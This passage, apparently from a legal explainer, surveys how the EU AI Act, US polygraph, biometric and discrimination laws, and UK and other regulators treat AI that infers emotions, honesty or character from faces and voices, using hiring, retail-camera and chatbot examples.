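| Ban on social scoring | Possibly, if the scoring covers a period of time and leads to unfair treatment |
| Duty to inform people | Probably |
| High-risk rules for hiring | Yes, from December 2027 |

Of the bans, the one on social scoring comes closest to covering judgments of character from faces or voices. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts reliability as a personal characteristic and a label such as "untrustworthy" as a score. Merely singling someone out for extra checks can count as unfavourable treatment. But the ban applies only to scoring over a period of time, and the guidelines suggest that a single rating based on data from one specific setting isn't enough. Rating someone once from one photograph would therefore probably fall outside the ban, while a chain of shops that scored its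 customers on every visit and shared the results might fall within it. The guidelines also warn against using the time condition to get around the ban, so a court could take a stricter view.

The duty to inform is easier to apply. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system professionally must tell the people exposed to it, except for some legally permitted uses against crime. The Act defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories based on their biometric data, and its preamble lists personality traits among the possible categories. Sorting faces into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" seems to meet that definition, even though the ban doesn't cover it. Outside work and education, the duty to inform may be the only specific rule in the Act that currently applies to such sorting.

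### Dates and penalties

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. The dates below for those rules come from the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans described above |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those bans, and the duty to inform people |
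| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring, emotion recognition and lie detectors for police and borders |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI covered by product safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU's AI Office enforces the bans and the duty to inform when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with the best-known chatbots. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would include a face-reading app that runs on another company's model. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for other breaches, according to Politis' *EU Begins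 Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The postponement does more than delay the rules, because a private company's high-risk system that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch an interview tool in 2027 and avoid the high-risk rules as long as it kept the design much the same. Software like iBorderCtrl is used by public authorities, so it gets a later deadline but no permanent exemption.

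The high-risk rules may also be weaker than they sound. They are meant to ensure that systems perform accurately and as intended, but a seller can report high accuracy for a system that only matches annotators' impressions. A program that reproduces prejudice could therefore pass unless regulators ask what the labels measure.

Other EU laws still apply to practices that the AI Act allows, such as using software to detect customers' emotions. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for breaking data protection law by using such software on recorded calls.

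### The United States

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test and from using the results of one. It covers voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device that gives "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty" of a person. The Act exempts government employers and lets private employers use a polygraph in some cases, such as an investigation into a specific theft.

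Congress passed this law long before AI interviews existed, but its definition depends on a device's purpose rather than how it works. A program that rates honesty from an applicant's face or voice seems to fit, though an employer could argue that software isn't a device. Federal regulations exclude written and oral honesty questionnaires, so a program that scores only a transcript is more likely to fall outside the law. The EU's ban on emotion recognition also depends on whether software analyses the body or the words.

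Massachusetts has its own lie detector law, which applicants have used against AI interviews. Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that its video interview had used facial analysis to assess his integrity, and that CVS hadn't given applicants the lie detector notice that state law requires. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test.

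Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 a federal court largely refused to dismiss such a claim against Hirevue. The law excludes photographs themselves, and companies may dispute whether a general-purpose model that converts a whole picture into numbers has scanned anyone's face geometry.

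The second, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, took effect in 2020. Employers who use AI to analyse applicants' videos must tell them beforehand, explain how the AI works and what characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. They must also delete a video within 30 days of an applicant's request. The law doesn't require evidence that the analysis works, so an employer who meets these requirements can still use a worthless test. Maryland requires employers to get an applicant's written consent before using facial recognition to create a template of the applicant's face during an interview.

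Newer state laws focus on discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups, even unintentionally. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits AI discrimination only when it is intentional. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, warn that software analysing tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, sex or disability.

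Federal disability law restricts selection tests that screen out disabled people unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Much of the legal concern about autistic or deaf applicants is based on this rule. Employers also can't require a medical examination before making a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test used for promotions was a medical examination because its designers intended it partly to reveal mental illness. By the same reasoning, an interview tool that detected signs of depression in a voice might be illegal even if its maker called the result "energy" or "enthusiasm".

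Consumer protection law covers both exaggerated claims and careless use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against the software company IntelliVision in 2024 for saying, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. A company that advertises "remarkable accuracy" at reading character risks similar action. But the FTC can't examine every app, so it has to choose its cases.

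### The United Kingdom and elsewhere

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's bans. In October 2022 its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against using emotion analysis, saying that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". It had not yet seen a system that met data protection requirements. In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the regulator moved from a general warning to setting a high bar for the lawful use of systems that infer emotions, subjective traits or intentions.

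British data protection law gives biometric data special protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Using a camera to assess an anonymous shopper's mood may therefore fall outside the strictest rules, but the ordinary requirements of fairness, necessity and accuracy can still apply.

In 2020 Canada's privacy commissioner and two provincial counterparts found that the property company Cadillac Fairview had used cameras inside shopping centre information screens to estimate visitors' age and sex without valid consent. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties on high-impact uses such as hiring, as the EU does, but doesn't ban using AI to infer emotions or character.

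### A shop camera that flags "suspicious" faces

The EU's AI Act doesn't necessarily ban shops from using cameras to detect suspicious customers. The European Commission says the ban on emotion recognition doesn't apply when a supermarket or bank uses cameras to conclude that someone is about to commit a robbery, as long as the system has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track employees. The ban on predicting crime probably doesn't apply either if the shop is only protecting its own property, though the shop would have a weaker case if its software predicted a specific crime.

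A supermarket may therefore check whether its customers look like robbers, but not whether its cashiers look happy. The law treats the two groups differently because employers have power over their staff, who can't easily object. But a shopper who doesn't know about the camera can't object either, and a false accusation of theft can do more harm than a low score for cheerfulness.

If a shop's camera infers customers' intentions, it will be a high-risk system from December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a similar example, a system that watches a concert crowd for aggressive moods. The shop may already have to tell customers about the system, and data protection law could prohibit its use.

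In the United States, the nearest precedent is the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company's system compared customers' faces with pictures of suspected shoplifters and produced thousands of false matches. Staff then followed, searched or accused innocent people. In 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. Rite Aid was at least looking for particular people it suspected of something. Flagging strangers because of how their faces look has a weaker basis, so the FTC's objections should apply to it more strongly.

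### An interview tool that rates honesty

EU law bans employers from using tools that infer applicants' emotions or intentions from their expressions or tone of voice, and this probably includes tools that infer honesty. The employer and the vendor of a banned tool could both face fines. The ban applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because it covers the inference itself.

The ban doesn't apply to a tool that scores only the words, but the high-risk rules will from December 2027. The draft guidelines cover software that scores spoken answers, including answers to an animated interviewer. According to the European Commission, the rules apply if the score appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job.

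A tool that rated honesty from a still portrait would be the hardest case. Its maker could say that it measures a trait and not an emotion, and then only the AI Act's high-risk rules and the laws on discrimination and data protection would clearly apply. The American polygraph law of 1988 is clearer on this point than the AI Act. It covers any device used to give an opinion about honesty, so an American employer would have more trouble using the same tool.

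### A private person and a date's photograph

Someone who uploads a date's photograph to a chatbot and asks whether the person looks trustworthy almost certainly breaks no AI law. The AI Act's duties don't apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, unless they use it to commit a crime. EU data protection law has a similar exception for household activities, but someone who posts the result online could lose that exception. No general American law forbids the question either.

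The company that provides the chatbot is still responsible for it. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to take proportionate measures against foreseeable banned uses, such as building in safeguards and prohibiting those uses in their terms. A provider may therefore break the law by supplying a system that readily answers when a user asks whether their date is gay, even though the user breaks no law by asking. The bans give the provider little reason to block questions that are only about trustworthiness. In either case, the person in the photograph has almost no protection, because they will probably never learn that anyone asked.

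### A full ban or rules for each use

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on inferring emotions with AI, apart from limited uses such as some in health care. The preamble to the AI Act partly supports their position, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology and doubts about whether its results are reliable or generalise. These problems exist in shops as well as offices. Supporters of a full ban can also argue that vendors could evade rules for each use by calling anger an attitude or honesty a personality trait, and that certifying a high-risk system would give it undeserved credibility.

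Defenders of separate rules point out that the same technology has good uses. The guidelines allow emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or improves access for blind people, and a careless ban could make these uses illegal. It might also stop researchers from testing models for prejudice, or doctors from checking a patient's voice for signs of disease. Separate rules can also reflect the evidence for each use, so that a tool that works for one purpose isn't restricted because others fail.

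This is a good reason to exempt medicine, research and accessibility, but not to leave character judgements to rules about particular settings. None of the beneficial uses requires software that rates a stranger's honesty for a shop, an employer or an insurer. A narrower ban could forbid organisations to base decisions about individuals on scores for honesty, criminality or other lasting traits inferred from a face or voice. It would still let devices report that someone is smiling, and it would close the gap between emotions and traits in the current law.

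Such a ban would have to distinguish tests of skill from judgments of character, because a test of spoken English also scores a voice. If lawmakers banned the software only because it is inaccurate, a vendor with better results could ask for an exception. But a ban based on privacy, as Prégent's arguments suggest, would still apply to a system that worked.
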